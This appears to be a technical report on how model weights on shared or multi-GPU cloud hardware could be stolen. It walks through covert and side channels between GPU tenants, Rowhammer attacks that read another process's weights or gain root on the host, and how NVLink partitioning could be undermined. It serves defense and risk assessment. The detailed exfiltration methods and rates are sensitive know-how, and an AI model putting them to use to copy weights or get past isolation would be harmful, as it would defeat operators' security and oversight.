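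김 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출*, reported that the Payco leak appeared to have spread from the NHN Cloud breach. Payco uses NHN Cloud, so the connection is plausible, but it doesn't show that the stolen data passed through a GPU server. There is still no public report of stolen model weights.

In response to the incident, Hong Jun-ho, a security professor at Sungshin Women's University, warned in an interview that attackers could steal AI models and training data as well as computing time (한, 2026, *GPU 뚫리면 고객사 서버까지…AI데이터센터 해킹 통로 곳곳에*). Hong wants data centers to watch for unusual GPU use, changes to administrators' rights, unauthorized jobs and transfers to outside systems.

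GPU monitoring is more likely to catch someone who steals computing time than someone who copies a model, since copying weights requires very little computation. Network monitoring may be more useful for detecting copying. At 1 gigabit per second, 20 GB of weights would take 160 seconds to leave the data center, a large transfer for a server that normally sends short text replies. An attacker could spread the transfer over several days, so an operator would also need to restrict which outside addresses the server can contact.

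## What can one tenant learn about another through hardware they share?

MIG and vGPU keep one tenant's programs from reading another's memory, but tenants on the same GPU still share some caches, links and driver code. One tenant's work can slow another's or push its entries out of a shared cache, and the second tenant can measure the effect with a timer. Researchers have used such measurements to work out which language model a neighbor is running and how long its answers are, but not to recover the model's weights.

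A side channel relies on signals that the victim's workload leaks unintentionally, while a covert channel needs a program on the victim's side to send them deliberately, for example by keeping a shared hardware unit busy for a 1 and idle for a 0. That program can send anything it can read, including model weights, but the attacker first has to get it into the victim's guest or container.

Either way, the attacker needs a share of the same physical GPU as the victim. It can't choose which tenants it shares with, so it may have to rent many shares before it gets one on a particular victim's GPU.

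### Time-sliced GPUs

Jin and colleagues used one vGPU guest on an A10 to spy on another. Their attacker controls only its own virtual machine and exploits no software flaw. The guests take turns on the GPU, so the attacker can't watch for a slowdown while the victim is working and needs a trace that lasts until its own next turn. The researchers found one in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), the cache that holds recent translations of virtual addresses.

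The attacker fills the TLB with its own translations, waits while the victim takes a turn on the GPU, then times its own memory accesses. A slow access means the victim's work pushed out that translation. Over many turns, the slow accesses form a pattern that depends on what the victim is doing. A data cache would work less well, because a program can use enough data in one turn to replace everything in it. Each TLB entry covers far more memory than a cache line, so more of the pattern survives.

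This wide coverage also made the attack harder to build. The A10's last-level TLB has 256 sets of eight entries. GPU programs normally get memory in 2 MB pages, so each entry covers 32 MB. To fill any set it chooses, an attacker would need 64 GB (32 MB × 8 × 256), but a vGPU on this card usually has 4 to 12 GB. Jin and colleagues found that memory allocated through a graphics interface comes in 64 KB pages. Each entry then covers 1 MB, which reduces the requirement to 2 GB.

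In the video game Counter-Strike 2, the attack revealed opponents hidden from view. On virtual desktops, it identified the web page a user was visiting with up to 91% accuracy. It wasn't tested on a language model, and would probably reveal less about one. Most language models read nearly all their weights for every token (a word or part of a word) they produce, so the pattern of addresses changes little with the content. The TLB also holds only addresses, so even a perfect view of it wouldn't include the value of any weight.

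Time slicing also leaks information through the length of each turn. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can measure how long a victim's turns last. The attacker runs an empty loop slightly too long to finish in one turn, so the GPU interrupts the loop, runs the victim, and then completes the loop. If the loop takes 3 milliseconds alone and 4.2 milliseconds when the victim runs in between, the victim's turn lasted about 1.2 milliseconds.

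The attacker here is an ordinary process without administrator rights, much like a container tenant under plain time sharing. Kim and colleagues tested GPUs from Nvidia's Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations. Their "neural network recovery" attack identified only which of 20 known architectures the victim was training, and did not copy the model itself. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both false matches and missed ones, was 94.40%, while a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

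Other programs running on the GPU make the signal harder to read. With a fixed number of them in the background, the score fell to 85.87%, and when the number varied a lot, it dropped as low as 50.16%. The attack also identified which of 200 popular websites a neighbor had opened in Chrome, with an average accuracy of 92.84%. Turning on MPS didn't lower the accuracy, which was 93.56% with MPS and 92.11% without it.

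### Early attacks on MIG

The first generation of MIG didn't divide the last-level TLB, so every instance on the card used the same one. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) discovered this in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* by repeatedly changing entries in the GPU's page tables while the TLB still held the old translations. The GPU went on using an old translation for as long as it stayed in the TLB, so a switch to the new one showed that the old one had been evicted.

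Researchers built a covert channel between two MIG instances on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service, using the last-level TLB that the instances share. It carried up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy, and more than 25,000 while the tenants were training neural networks. The last-level TLB normally sees little traffic, because each instance's own smaller TLBs handle most translations. This suits a covert channel, whose sender can create traffic at will, but leaves little for an attacker to observe through a side channel.

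In a preliminary side-channel test, Zhang and colleagues identified which of six machine learning frameworks a neighbor was using, with 100% accuracy. But Gu, Levine and colleagues say the TLB attack can identify a victim's model only while it is loading, and Nvidia says it closed this channel in the Hopper generation.

*Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tenant can also detect another instance's transfers over the shared PCIe link by timing its own. A model that fits in GPU memory hardly uses the link once it has loaded. Gu, Levine and colleagues therefore consider this attack hard to use against a served model, unless the model is too big for the GPU and its weights keep moving over the link.

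Miao and colleagues found more leaks under MPS. On a GeForce RTX 3080, the memory clock rose from 405 MHz to 9,251 MHz when any program started on the GPU, and a user without administrator rights could read the clock speed. The load on the card's video engines was also visible. These signals are crude, but an operator would have to divide or hide many parts of a GPU to block signals like these.

### Memory barriers on the H100

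Gu, Levine and colleagues found a leak that works while a model is answering requests. It comes from memory barriers, instructions that make the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. On an H100, a barrier in one MIG instance also affects the other instances' L2 cache slices. The GPU issues barriers whenever a program launches, and a language model runs as a long series of small GPU programs. One answer from GPT-Neo 1.3B involved about 19,000 launches.

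The attacker repeatedly times a certain kind of memory read in its own instance. Frequent launches in the victim's instance slow these reads by about 0.7%, or roughly 11 clock cycles out of 1,570. The measurements are stable enough for this small difference to reveal when the victim's launches are frequent and when they are sparse.

The researchers recorded 300 three-second traces of each of 20 public language models and trained a classifier to tell the models apart, with an F1 score of 94.28%. They could also distinguish the two stages of an answer. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, launching a few long programs, then writes its answer one token at a time, launching many short ones. The researchers estimated the number of tokens in GPT-Neo's answer from the length of the second stage. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the estimate was exactly right 97.4% of the time.

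This precision requires the model to handle one request at a time. Busy servers usually process many requests together, so the attacker would see several answers end at different times without knowing which user received each one. The prompt's length was also hard to estimate for some models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, which processes its prompt too quickly.

The leak is worse on newer hardware. An H200 behaved like the H100, but on an A100 and an A30, launching a program didn't cause barriers that other instances could detect. The attack on language models therefore failed on those cards, though a covert channel still worked because a sender can issue barriers deliberately. The covert channel on the H100 carried at most 1,570 bits per second after allowing for errors, and 770 when two other workloads were launching programs frequently.

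The researchers also found that when a GPU process closes, the card empties the L2 cache in every MIG instance, even though MIG partitions that cache. This happens too rarely for an attacker to learn much from it.

A tenant can hide its launches by running a second program that issues random barriers, but barriers slow down any other work in the same instance. Running the second program in a separate rented instance avoids the slowdown but costs more. The tenant can also merge its small programs into fewer, longer ones, but this takes a lot of engineering and may be impossible for code in Nvidia's closed libraries.

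### Page migration on the GH200

The page-migration counters that MIG instances share on the GH200 also leak information. Nazaraliyev and colleagues worked out that there are 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and that each covers a 2 MB region of the CPU's memory.

In their first covert channel, the receiver relies on the driver moving a page to the GPU after 256 reads. It reads one of its own pages just under 256 times, then pauses. To send a 1, the sender reads enough other pages to take over the receiver's counter, so the count is lost and the page stays where it is when the receiver finishes its reads. To send a 0, the sender does nothing, and the page moves. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. With two sets of counters, it reached 15,500 bits per second with about 5% errors.

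The second channel uses the containers' shared driver instead of the counters. The driver handles requests to move pages one at a time and sometimes waits for other memory operations, so a tenant can detect its neighbors' activity by timing how long its own pages take to move. As a covert channel, this reached 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but only about half of the attempts worked.

The researchers used the driver's delays as a side channel to identify which of 20 language models a neighbor was running, with an F1 score of about 94% when they trained and tested on the same platform. When they trained a classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. That test relied on the burst of activity as a model loads, which an attacker would have few chances to record on a server that keeps the same model loaded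 for weeks.

The researchers also estimated the combined length of prompt and answer for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with a mean error of 4.6 tokens. The lengths in their 20 tests ranged from 23 to 146 tokens, so the error is small for long answers but considerable for short ones. They detected the end of each answer from the pattern the GPU process produced as it shut down. A model server normally keeps running between requests, so the method might not work on one.

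A tenant can be exposed even without using the GPU. The driver also waits for some changes to a program's main memory, and the researchers could tell 25 CPU benchmarks apart with up to 89% accuracy by timing those waits.

Giving each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver should remove some of this contention, but the vGPU Manager still handles requests from all the guests. Nazaraliyev and colleagues leave open whether delays in the manager would leak information in the same way. They also cite *MIGraine*, in which Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida demonstrated leaks through page faults between MIG instances that belonged to separate vGPUs, so separate guest drivers evidently don't close every channel.

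### Nvidia's replies

Zhang and colleagues reported the shared TLB to Nvidia in October 2022. Nvidia opened a ticket, but the researchers had heard nothing more by the time they published. Nvidia acknowledged receiving the report from Miao and colleagues. In March 2025, it told Jin and colleagues that the vGPU leak was not a bug, but that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better.

Gu, Levine and colleagues received a similar answer about memory barriers. Nvidia gave them no plan for Hopper cards but said that stronger isolation in Blackwell makes the signal harder to distinguish from noise. The researchers also contacted AMD, whose MI300X can be partitioned in a comparable way, though they had no AMD card to test. AMD said it would advise customers to keep following its usual practices against side channels.

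Nvidia was most direct in rejecting the findings of Nazaraliyev and colleagues. It did not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse-grained and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. This is true of the setup they tested, because the leaks arise in the counters and the driver, both of which MIG tenants in containers share.

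The description "coarse-grained" is accurate for model weights. It is less reassuring to a customer who chose MIG to hide what it runs and how its users behave, because Nvidia promotes MIG as giving each instance its own isolated path through the memory system.

### Why identifying a model doesn't reveal its weights

The classifiers in these studies can identify only models the attacker has recorded in advance. Both sets of 20 language models were public, and the largest in the GH200 study had about 3 billion parameters. If a victim runs one of these models unchanged, the attacker can download the weights.

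To identify a private model, the attacker would first need recordings of it, perhaps made by sending it requests while sharing its GPU. Without them, the classifier would probably return the most similar public model. This could still be useful, because many companies retrain a public model on their own data, which changes the weights but usually not the sequence of GPU programs. An attacker might therefore learn which public model the company started from, but not what the retraining changed.

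A model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, has some value to a competitor, who can use it to build a copy but must train that copy before it is useful. Token counts reveal more about the users than about the model. For instance, a long prompt with a short answer suggests that the user asked for a summary.

The side channels described so far can't easily reveal a model's weights, because they measure when the GPU works and which hardware it uses. Multiplying two matrices takes the same steps whether a weight is 0.1 or 0.2, so even a year of recorded launches would give an attacker almost no information about individual weights.

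### Sending weights through a covert channel

A covert channel avoids this problem because the sender can read the weights and transmit them directly. The obstacle is speed. The 140 GB of weights in a model with 70 billion parameters come to 1.12 trillion bits:

1,120,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8,500 bits per second ≈ 132 million seconds ≈ 4.2 years

Correcting errors makes it slower. Gu, Levine and colleagues use a standard formula for the capacity of a channel with errors:

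capacity = raw speed × (1 − H(e))

*e* is the share of bits that arrive wrong, and H(e) is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty those errors create. For 1.5% errors, H(e) is about 0.11, so the usable speed is about 7,500 bits per second and the transfer takes 4.7 years.

A 140 GB model is also an unlikely target, because it is too big for a MIG instance on an 80 GB card. The table therefore includes a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 16 GB. The H100 speed accounts for errors, while the others are raw speeds.

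| Covert channel between MIG instances | Bits per second | Time for 16 GB | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory barriers (H100) | 1,570 | 2.6 years | 23 years |
| Driver delays (GH200) | 8,100 | 183 days | 4.4 years |
| Migration counters, one set (GH200) | 8,500 | 174 days | 4.2 years |
| Migration counters, two sets (GH200) | 15,500 | 96 days | 2.3 years |
| Shared TLB (first-generation MIG) | 31,000 | 48 days | 1.1 years |

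Channels over the links between GPUs are still too slow to move large amounts of data quickly. *NVBleed* (2025) reports 70,590 bits per second for a channel over NVLink, and at that rate 140 GB would take about six months.

The sender might be a malicious software library that the victim installed, or code planted by an insider. If it can reach the internet, it doesn't need a covert channel, since an ordinary network connection could carry 16 GB in a couple of minutes. Covert channels matter mainly when the operator has blocked outgoing traffic. Even then, a transfer lasting months could fail if the victim restarts, moves to another GPU or replaces the model.

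Smaller secrets are at much greater risk. Some companies store their changes to a public model in a separate file called an adapter, which may be only 100 MB. Leaking a file that size at 8,500 bits per second takes about 26 hours. Leaking a 256-bit disk key takes 0.03 seconds, and an attacker who has already copied the encrypted weight file could then use the key to decrypt all of it. An operator that relies on blocking network traffic to protect its weights should keep such keys away from any code it doesn't trust, or give the workload a whole GPU.

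### Recovering weights from physical measurements

No public study has shown a co-tenant recovering a model's weights through a side channel. The attacks that have recovered some weights measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the values the chip processes.

One common method is correlation power analysis. The attacker records the chip's power use as it processes many known inputs. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how the power would vary from one input to the next, as *Guess My Weight* (2026) explains, and then keeps the value whose predictions fit best. The predictions usually concern a running sum, because a chip computes a layer by multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results:

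new sum = old sum + weight × input

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested the limits of this method by simulating an attacker who sees the predicted signal with no noise. Such an attacker can recover the key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten recordings, but could need more than 150,000 to recover even a simple neural network exactly.

Rounding is one reason. In a common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding a product of either 0.003 or 0.0015 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which of the two corresponding weights is correct. Deeper layers are even harder because the values that reach them vary less between inputs.

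An approximate copy that works about as well as the original is much easier to get. In the simulation, this took 5,000 recordings for a network with eight layers and 20,000 for one with 11. For ResNet-18, an image classifier that the researchers count as having 21 layers, 200,000 weren't enough. The number of recordings needed grew exponentially with depth, and the total number of weights seemed to matter little. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million recordings.

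Qaiss and colleagues conclude that exact recovery of a full model under realistic conditions remains an open problem. Earlier attacks on real hardware, including GPUs, recovered only a few weights from the first layers of small models, or required the attacker to know the preceding weights already. Large language models often have dozens of layers, each with several matrices, so this method looks far from practical against them, though a better one may be found. The simulation covered image classifiers, and its limits apply to one family of attacks.

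*Kraken* (2026) points out that an attacker may not need every weight. If the victim retrained only part of a public model, for example, the attacker would need just that part. The paper also includes a proof of concept that detected signals in the far field, beyond the chip's immediate surroundings, from a language model on an RTX 4090. The attack still requires an antenna within range of the card, so the threat comes from people with access to the building, not from a customer who rents a share of the GPU.

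## Can induced memory errors let a tenant read or alter another's GPU memory?

Side channels reveal what a neighbor is running, but not its weights. Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory that the attacker has no permission to change. In 2026, researchers used Rowhammer to read a language model's weights from a GPU shared by the attacker and the victim. The published attacks work on Nvidia desktop and workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, and they run under a driver on the host. No one has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack against MIG, vGPU or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type on the GPUs that serve most large models.

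### How repeated access flips bits

A memory chip stores each bit as a charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. To read any cell, the chip has to open its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. Charge also leaks away by itself, so the chip restores every row at regular intervals (32 milliseconds in GDDR6). If a program makes the chip open the same rows often enough within one interval, a bit in a neighboring row can flip.

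Hu, Brown and colleagues found in *GDDRHammer* (2026) that inducing an error on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, typically takes about 11,000 row openings. Each memory chip is divided into several banks, which open one row at a time. A bank can open a row about every 47 nanoseconds, or roughly 680,000 times in 32 milliseconds.

As a defense, memory makers have built chips that detect rows a program opens unusually often and restore their neighbors early. Attackers get around it by opening many other rows as decoys. Page tables can't prevent the attack, because the attacker accesses only its own memory and the damage to the neighboring row is electrical.

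### Why a page table is the better target

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on an Nvidia card, eight across four memory banks of an RTX A6000. A single flip in a model's weights cut its accuracy from 80% to about 1%, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*. One flip can do this much damage because, in a common 16-bit format, it can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which swamps the rest of the calculation.

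This ruins the victim's model but doesn't let the attacker read it. Flipping a bit in a page table can let the attacker read it. If the flip changes the address in a page table entry by 16 MB, the program's next access to that page goes to a page 16 MB away.

The 2026 attacks induce such a flip in the attacker's own page table. They arrange memory so that the altered entry points to another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker's program can then edit that table like ordinary data to map any page on the card. The victim's weights stay intact, so checking them for errors wouldn't reveal the theft.

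Each entry also records whether its page is in GPU memory or in the host's main memory. An attacker who can edit entries can therefore make the GPU read or write main memory by DMA, wherever the IOMMU allows it.

### From damaged models to stolen weights

Hu and colleagues tested 17 RTX A6000s and induced bit flips on 16. On one card, an ordinary program gained read and write access to all GPU memory and all of the host's main memory in 63 seconds on average. In *GeForge* (2026), Wan, Guo and colleagues got similar access from more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They altered an entry one level higher, which points to a whole page table, to point to a forged table instead.

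Neither attack reached the host's memory when the IOMMU was on. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that BIOS settings leave it off by default. Hosts that pass devices to virtual machines normally need the IOMMU, so the default mainly endangers servers that run only containers.

The attack most relevant to model theft is *GPUBreach* (2026), by Lin, Yan and colleagues. The attacker and the victim were separate processes on an RTX A6000, and the attack works whether they take turns on the GPU or run together under MPS. Finding a usable bit flip took about three hours, and the attack itself took 17 seconds on average. The attacker could then read the weights of a language model from a running server. Reading 2 MB took 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds, so a 16 GB model would take a few seconds, compared with 48 days over the fastest covert channel between MIG instances.

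The researchers used the same access to alter a model's behavior without changing its weights. They replaced one instruction in Nvidia's matrix multiplication library while it was in GPU memory. This cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%, with little change in speed.

Lin, Yan and colleagues also took over the host with the IOMMU enabled, by exploiting a flaw in the GPU driver. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to the buffers through which its firmware sends messages to the driver. The driver used the lengths in those messages without checking them, so a false length made it overwrite other kernel memory. This let the attacker become root, the account with full control of the operating system.

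The L4, a data center card, produced no bit flips, so the researchers simulated them to repeat this last step. The driver flaw therefore doesn't depend on a particular GPU, but an attacker still needs to gain control of the card's page tables.

### What happened when researchers turned on error correction

All of these attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data so the hardware can repair errors. Nvidia recommended it after GPUHammer and wrote in a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem," which was a reasonable claim at eight flips per card.

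*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) greatly increased the number of bit flips by opening the rows next to the target far more often than the decoys. With ECC off, the attack caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. It caused about 378,000 per gigabyte on an RTX A5000. With so many flips, several sometimes land close enough together to defeat the error-correcting code.

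On these cards, ECC appears to use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It corrects one flipped bit and detects two. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes the wrong bit and reports a successful correction.

The researchers hammered four banks of an RTX A6000 with ECC on. They caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. Both kinds led to root on the host, under different conditions:

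- The undetected error let the researchers use the GPUBreach method, which works even with the IOMMU on.
- After a detected error, the GPU kept running programs for up to 10 milliseconds before it shut them down. This was long enough to take over the host only with the IOMMU off.

The attack against both defenses thus relies on a single error on one card. But the researchers tested only four of the card's 384 banks, so there are probably more such errors. They worked on their own machine with no other tenant, and didn't demonstrate stealing another customer's data with ECC on.

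The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gains root access with error correction (ECC) on for all four GPU models in the study. But the researchers showed this only on the A6000. They rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on.

| Attack | Card | Who shared it in the test | Result | Nvidia's response |
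|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | Attacker's and victim's processes | Damaged a model's accuracy | Turn on ECC |
| *GDDRHammer* | RTX A6000 | No other tenant | Access to all GPU and main memory with the IOMMU off | Turn on ECC |
| *GeForge* | RTX 3060 | No other tenant | Access to all GPU and main memory with the IOMMU off | General advice to turn on ECC |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | Attacker's and victim's processes | Read model weights; root on the host with the IOMMU on | Might update its notice |
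| *GPUThor* | RTX A6000 with ECC on | No other tenant | Root on the host | New notice in August 2026 |

All five cards have GDDR6 memory. Google, which also received the GPUBreach report, paid the researchers a bounty of $600.

### Are ECC and the IOMMU still worth using?

Both defenses make an attack much harder. On the RTX A6000, the whole GPUThor attack took about a minute with ECC off, but with ECC on, it took about four days just to find a suitable set of bit flips without causing a detected error.

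The card also counts the errors that ECC repairs, so a sudden rise could warn the operator of an attack in progress. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an undetected error doesn't trigger the card's process for retiring faulty rows. The operator would need to respond early, before the attacker finds a set of bit flips that works.

Turning on ECC reduces usable memory by 6.25%, or 3 GB on an RTX A6000, and slows the card by up to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards. The extra memory and speed are not worth the risk for a provider that rents these cards to strangers.

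ECC can turn an attempt to steal data into an outage. On the RTX A6000, a detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. Lin, Qu and colleagues caused about one such error an hour. If each repair takes 0.3 hours, a figure they took from a study of a large GPU cluster, the server would be down for about five and a half hours a day.

After GPUThor, OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, warned its members that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem. It told them to check that ECC and the IOMMU were both on, starting with shared machines and GDDR6 cards. A driver update could still close GPUBreach's route past the IOMMU by checking the messages that the attack forged. GPUThor also advises against sharing a GPU between customers at all.

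### What is known about data center GPUs

None of these studies produced bit flips in HBM. *GPUHammer* reports none on an A100, and Lin, Qu and colleagues found none on an A30. They also found none on the A10, L4 or L40, which are data center cards with GDDR6, so memory type isn't the only factor. The maker's defense inside the chip probably matters too.

These negative results are weak evidence of safety. In the GPUThor tests, the researchers hammered only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards, using patterns they had developed for other models. The RTX A6000 also looked fairly resistant in 2025, when researchers found only eight bit flips. Hu and colleagues cite a separate study that found Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips.

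None of the studies reports a test on an H100 or a later HBM card. Lin, Yan and colleagues say Nvidia's July 2025 notice suggests that some Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected, but this isn't evidence that anyone has attacked them. Each HBM3 chip has built-in error correction, in addition to any that the GPU provides. Researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5, the main memory of recent servers.

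Nvidia's server GPUs from the A100 onward can also respond to a detected error by stopping only the affected program, which makes it harder for one tenant to crash the others. This doesn't help against errors the hardware misses.

### How the four choices compare

An attacker can flip bits in a neighbor's data only if both tenants have rows in the same memory bank. To steal model weights, an attacker can instead flip bits in its own page table, and the result depends on whether anything else limits where the altered entry can point. An attack on the driver exposes other tenants only if the driver runs on the host.

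| Arrangement | Do tenants share memory chips? | Driver exposed to the attacker's GPU programs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers with time sharing or MPS | Yes | On the host | Tested on GDDR6 cards |
| MIG in containers | Probably not | On the host | Inference |
| MIG-backed vGPU | Only within one instance | In the attacker's guest | Inference |
| Time-sliced vGPU | Yes | In the attacker's guest | Inference |
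| SR-IOV | Yes, if guests share a card | In the attacker's guest | Inference |
| Passthrough | No | In the attacker's guest | Inference |

MIG gives each instance its own memory channels, so a tenant should be able to flip bits only in its own share of memory. The tenant might still corrupt its own page table, and no one has tested whether the hardware would then block access to another instance. Lin, Yan and colleagues list the effect of MIG as unknown. If tenants run in containers, an attacker who controlled its own page table might not need to cross the partition, because it could attack the host's driver instead.

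Lin, Yan and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to time-sliced vGPUs because it needs unified memory, which Nvidia turns off on those vGPUs. This is limited reassurance, since GDDRHammer gained control of a card without unified memory. Nvidia's hardware may confine each guest to its own share of memory even after a bit flip, but nobody has publicly tested this. If the hardware doesn't, an attacker could read every guest's weights on that card without breaking into the host.

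The studies covered only Nvidia cards, so the risk under AMD's and Intel's SR-IOV is also untested. On AMD cards, the limit on each guest's memory range should still apply if a bit flip changes the guest's page table. Intel cards keep the second stage of address translation in GPU memory, where a flip could in principle redirect one guest's address to another guest's weights.

With passthrough, no other tenant shares the card with the attacker, and a working IOMMU confines the GPU to the attacker's own guest. The attack may still leave the card slightly worse for the next tenant. The card replaces a memory row after each detected error, and each bank has eight spare rows. Lin, Qu and colleagues used up all the spares in one bank within 18 hours, after which errors in that bank persisted through resets. A provider should therefore check a card's record of replaced rows before renting it out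 again.

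## What changes when the weights are spread over several linked GPUs?

Passthrough, SR-IOV, vGPU and MIG all start from a single card, but a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each needs two H100s. Larger models may need all eight GPUs in a server, or dozens in a rack. These GPUs read each other's memory over links that bypass PCIe, so the IOMMU doesn't check the traffic, and a developer also has to trust whatever controls the links.

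### How one GPU reads another's memory

Operators commonly split every layer of a large model across the GPUs. With eight GPUs, each holds an eighth of every large matrix, multiplies its part by the input, and exchanges partial results with the others. This happens in every layer for every token, so the links have to be fast.

Nvidia connects GPUs with NVLink. Sample output in the partition guide for the GB200, a Blackwell system, shows one GPU with 18 links of 50 GB per second each (NVIDIA, 2025). Together they carry 900 GB per second, enough to read all 180 GB of a large GPU's memory in 0.2 seconds, compared with nine seconds over PCIe at 20 GB per second.

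A GPU's page tables can point to memory on another GPU as well as its own. When a program reads such an address, its GPU requests the data over NVLink and the other GPU returns it. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2023) showed that the program doesn't have to run anything on that other GPU. The data crosses the links in plaintext unless confidential computing encrypts them.

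On servers with IBM's POWER9 processors, NVLink joined Nvidia V100 GPUs directly in groups of two to four. Linux didn't control those links, so a kernel change called *powerpc/powernv/npu* put linked GPUs in one IOMMU group, which meant the host couldn't give them to different guests. In a later patch, Kardashevskiy (2019) proposed disabling individual links through the GPU's control registers. A disabled link stays off until the host resets the card, so a guest can't simply turn it back on.

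Newer eight-GPU servers connect the GPUs through switch chips called NVSwitches. An H100 server has four, and each GPU has four links to each of two switches and five to each of the other two. Every GPU can physically reach every other, so the switches' routing tables have to keep tenants apart. A privileged Nvidia program called Fabric Manager sets up this routing. On Blackwell servers, it works with a second program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, which fills in the tables.

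### Who controls the switches

The guide to Fabric Manager, which NVIDIA (2019) has since extended to Blackwell, describes three ways to run virtual machines on these servers.

With full passthrough, a guest gets the switches along with the GPUs and runs Fabric Manager itself. If the guest has all eight GPUs, no other tenant can use the links. An intruder who takes over Fabric Manager gains little, because it runs inside the guest that already holds the weights.

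On A100 servers, a provider can also give smaller guests their own switches. A guest with four GPUs gets three switches and can use half of each GPU's 12 links. The hypervisor has to keep the guests apart by blocking the other links and filtering each guest's access to the switches' control registers. It also has to stop each guest's other devices from reaching those registers, since a network card could otherwise use DMA to bypass the filter. A mistake could connect one guest's GPUs to another's.

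Nvidia instead recommends that a small service virtual machine control all the switches and that the guests get only GPUs. Before a guest starts, the hypervisor asks Fabric Manager to activate a partition, a group of GPUs that can use NVLink together. Fabric Manager then programs the switches to block access to GPUs outside the group. An attacker who took over the service virtual machine could undo this separation and might expose the memory of every GPU on the board, without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor.

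From the H100 onward, guests' GPUs send special packets over NVLink to the service virtual machine, to get their link settings and to adjust the switches to the workload. NVIDIA nevertheless lists as an advantage that guests don't need to communicate directly with that machine. A malicious guest may be able to send malformed packets, so Fabric Manager is exposed to guests in much the same way as the vGPU Manager.

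With vGPU, Fabric Manager runs on the host. The switches initially block all traffic between GPUs, and the hypervisor calls Fabric Manager to activate a partition for particular virtual functions. Only one virtual function can use a GPU's links at a time, so guests that share a card can't both use them. A card in MIG mode can't exchange data with other GPUs over NVLink at all. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) describes Fabric Manager working with the vGPU Manager and the host's GPU driver on VMware hosts. A guest that broke into the vGPU Manager might therefore reach the weights on GPUs it doesn't share.

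| Arrangement | What decides which GPUs can reach each other | What its compromise could expose |
|---|---|---|
| One guest with all GPUs and switches | Fabric Manager in the guest | That guest's own weights |
| Smaller guests with their own switches | The hypervisor | All guests' weights |
| Service virtual machine | Fabric Manager in that machine, at the hypervisor's request | GPU memory of all guests on the board |
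| vGPU | Fabric Manager on the host | All guests' weights |

In all four, a malicious hypervisor can still read the weights without using NVLink.

Operators are more likely to notice a partition that is too strict than one that is too loose. On A100 and H100 servers, a GPU's traffic stalls and the system logs an error if the switches wrongly block its requests, but everything seems to work if they wrongly allow them. Nvidia supplies a tool that reads the routing tables and counts the links between each pair of GPUs, and advises running it whenever a partition starts or ends. The tool doesn't support B200 and B300 servers.

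### Splitting an eight-GPU server

Suppose a developer serves a model with 300 billion parameters on a server with eight H100s. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 600 GB, or 75 GB per GPU. A single guest has all the GPUs and the switches that link them, so the main threats are the host and anyone who breaks into the guest.

To save money, the developer compresses the weights to 1 byte each. The model now takes up 300 GB and fits on four GPUs, again with 75 GB on each. The provider rents the other four to a new tenant. Nvidia's table of passthrough configurations for H100 servers lists only guests with one or eight GPUs, so the provider moves to a service virtual machine.

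The provider first shuts down the old guest and resets the GPUs and switches. GPUs 5 to 8 held half of the uncompressed model, so the provider has to make sure their memory is clear before the new tenant gets them. Fabric Manager then activates one partition with GPUs 1 to 4 and another with GPUs 5 to 8. Each GPU keeps all 18 of its links, but the switches now block traffic between the two groups.

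The developer now depends on Fabric Manager to keep the new tenant from reaching the weights. If the tenant took over Fabric Manager, perhaps through packets its GPUs send, it might be able to copy all 300 GB over NVLink within seconds. The two guests also share a hypervisor and possibly PCIe switches, so hypervisor escapes and mistakes in ACS settings become threats.

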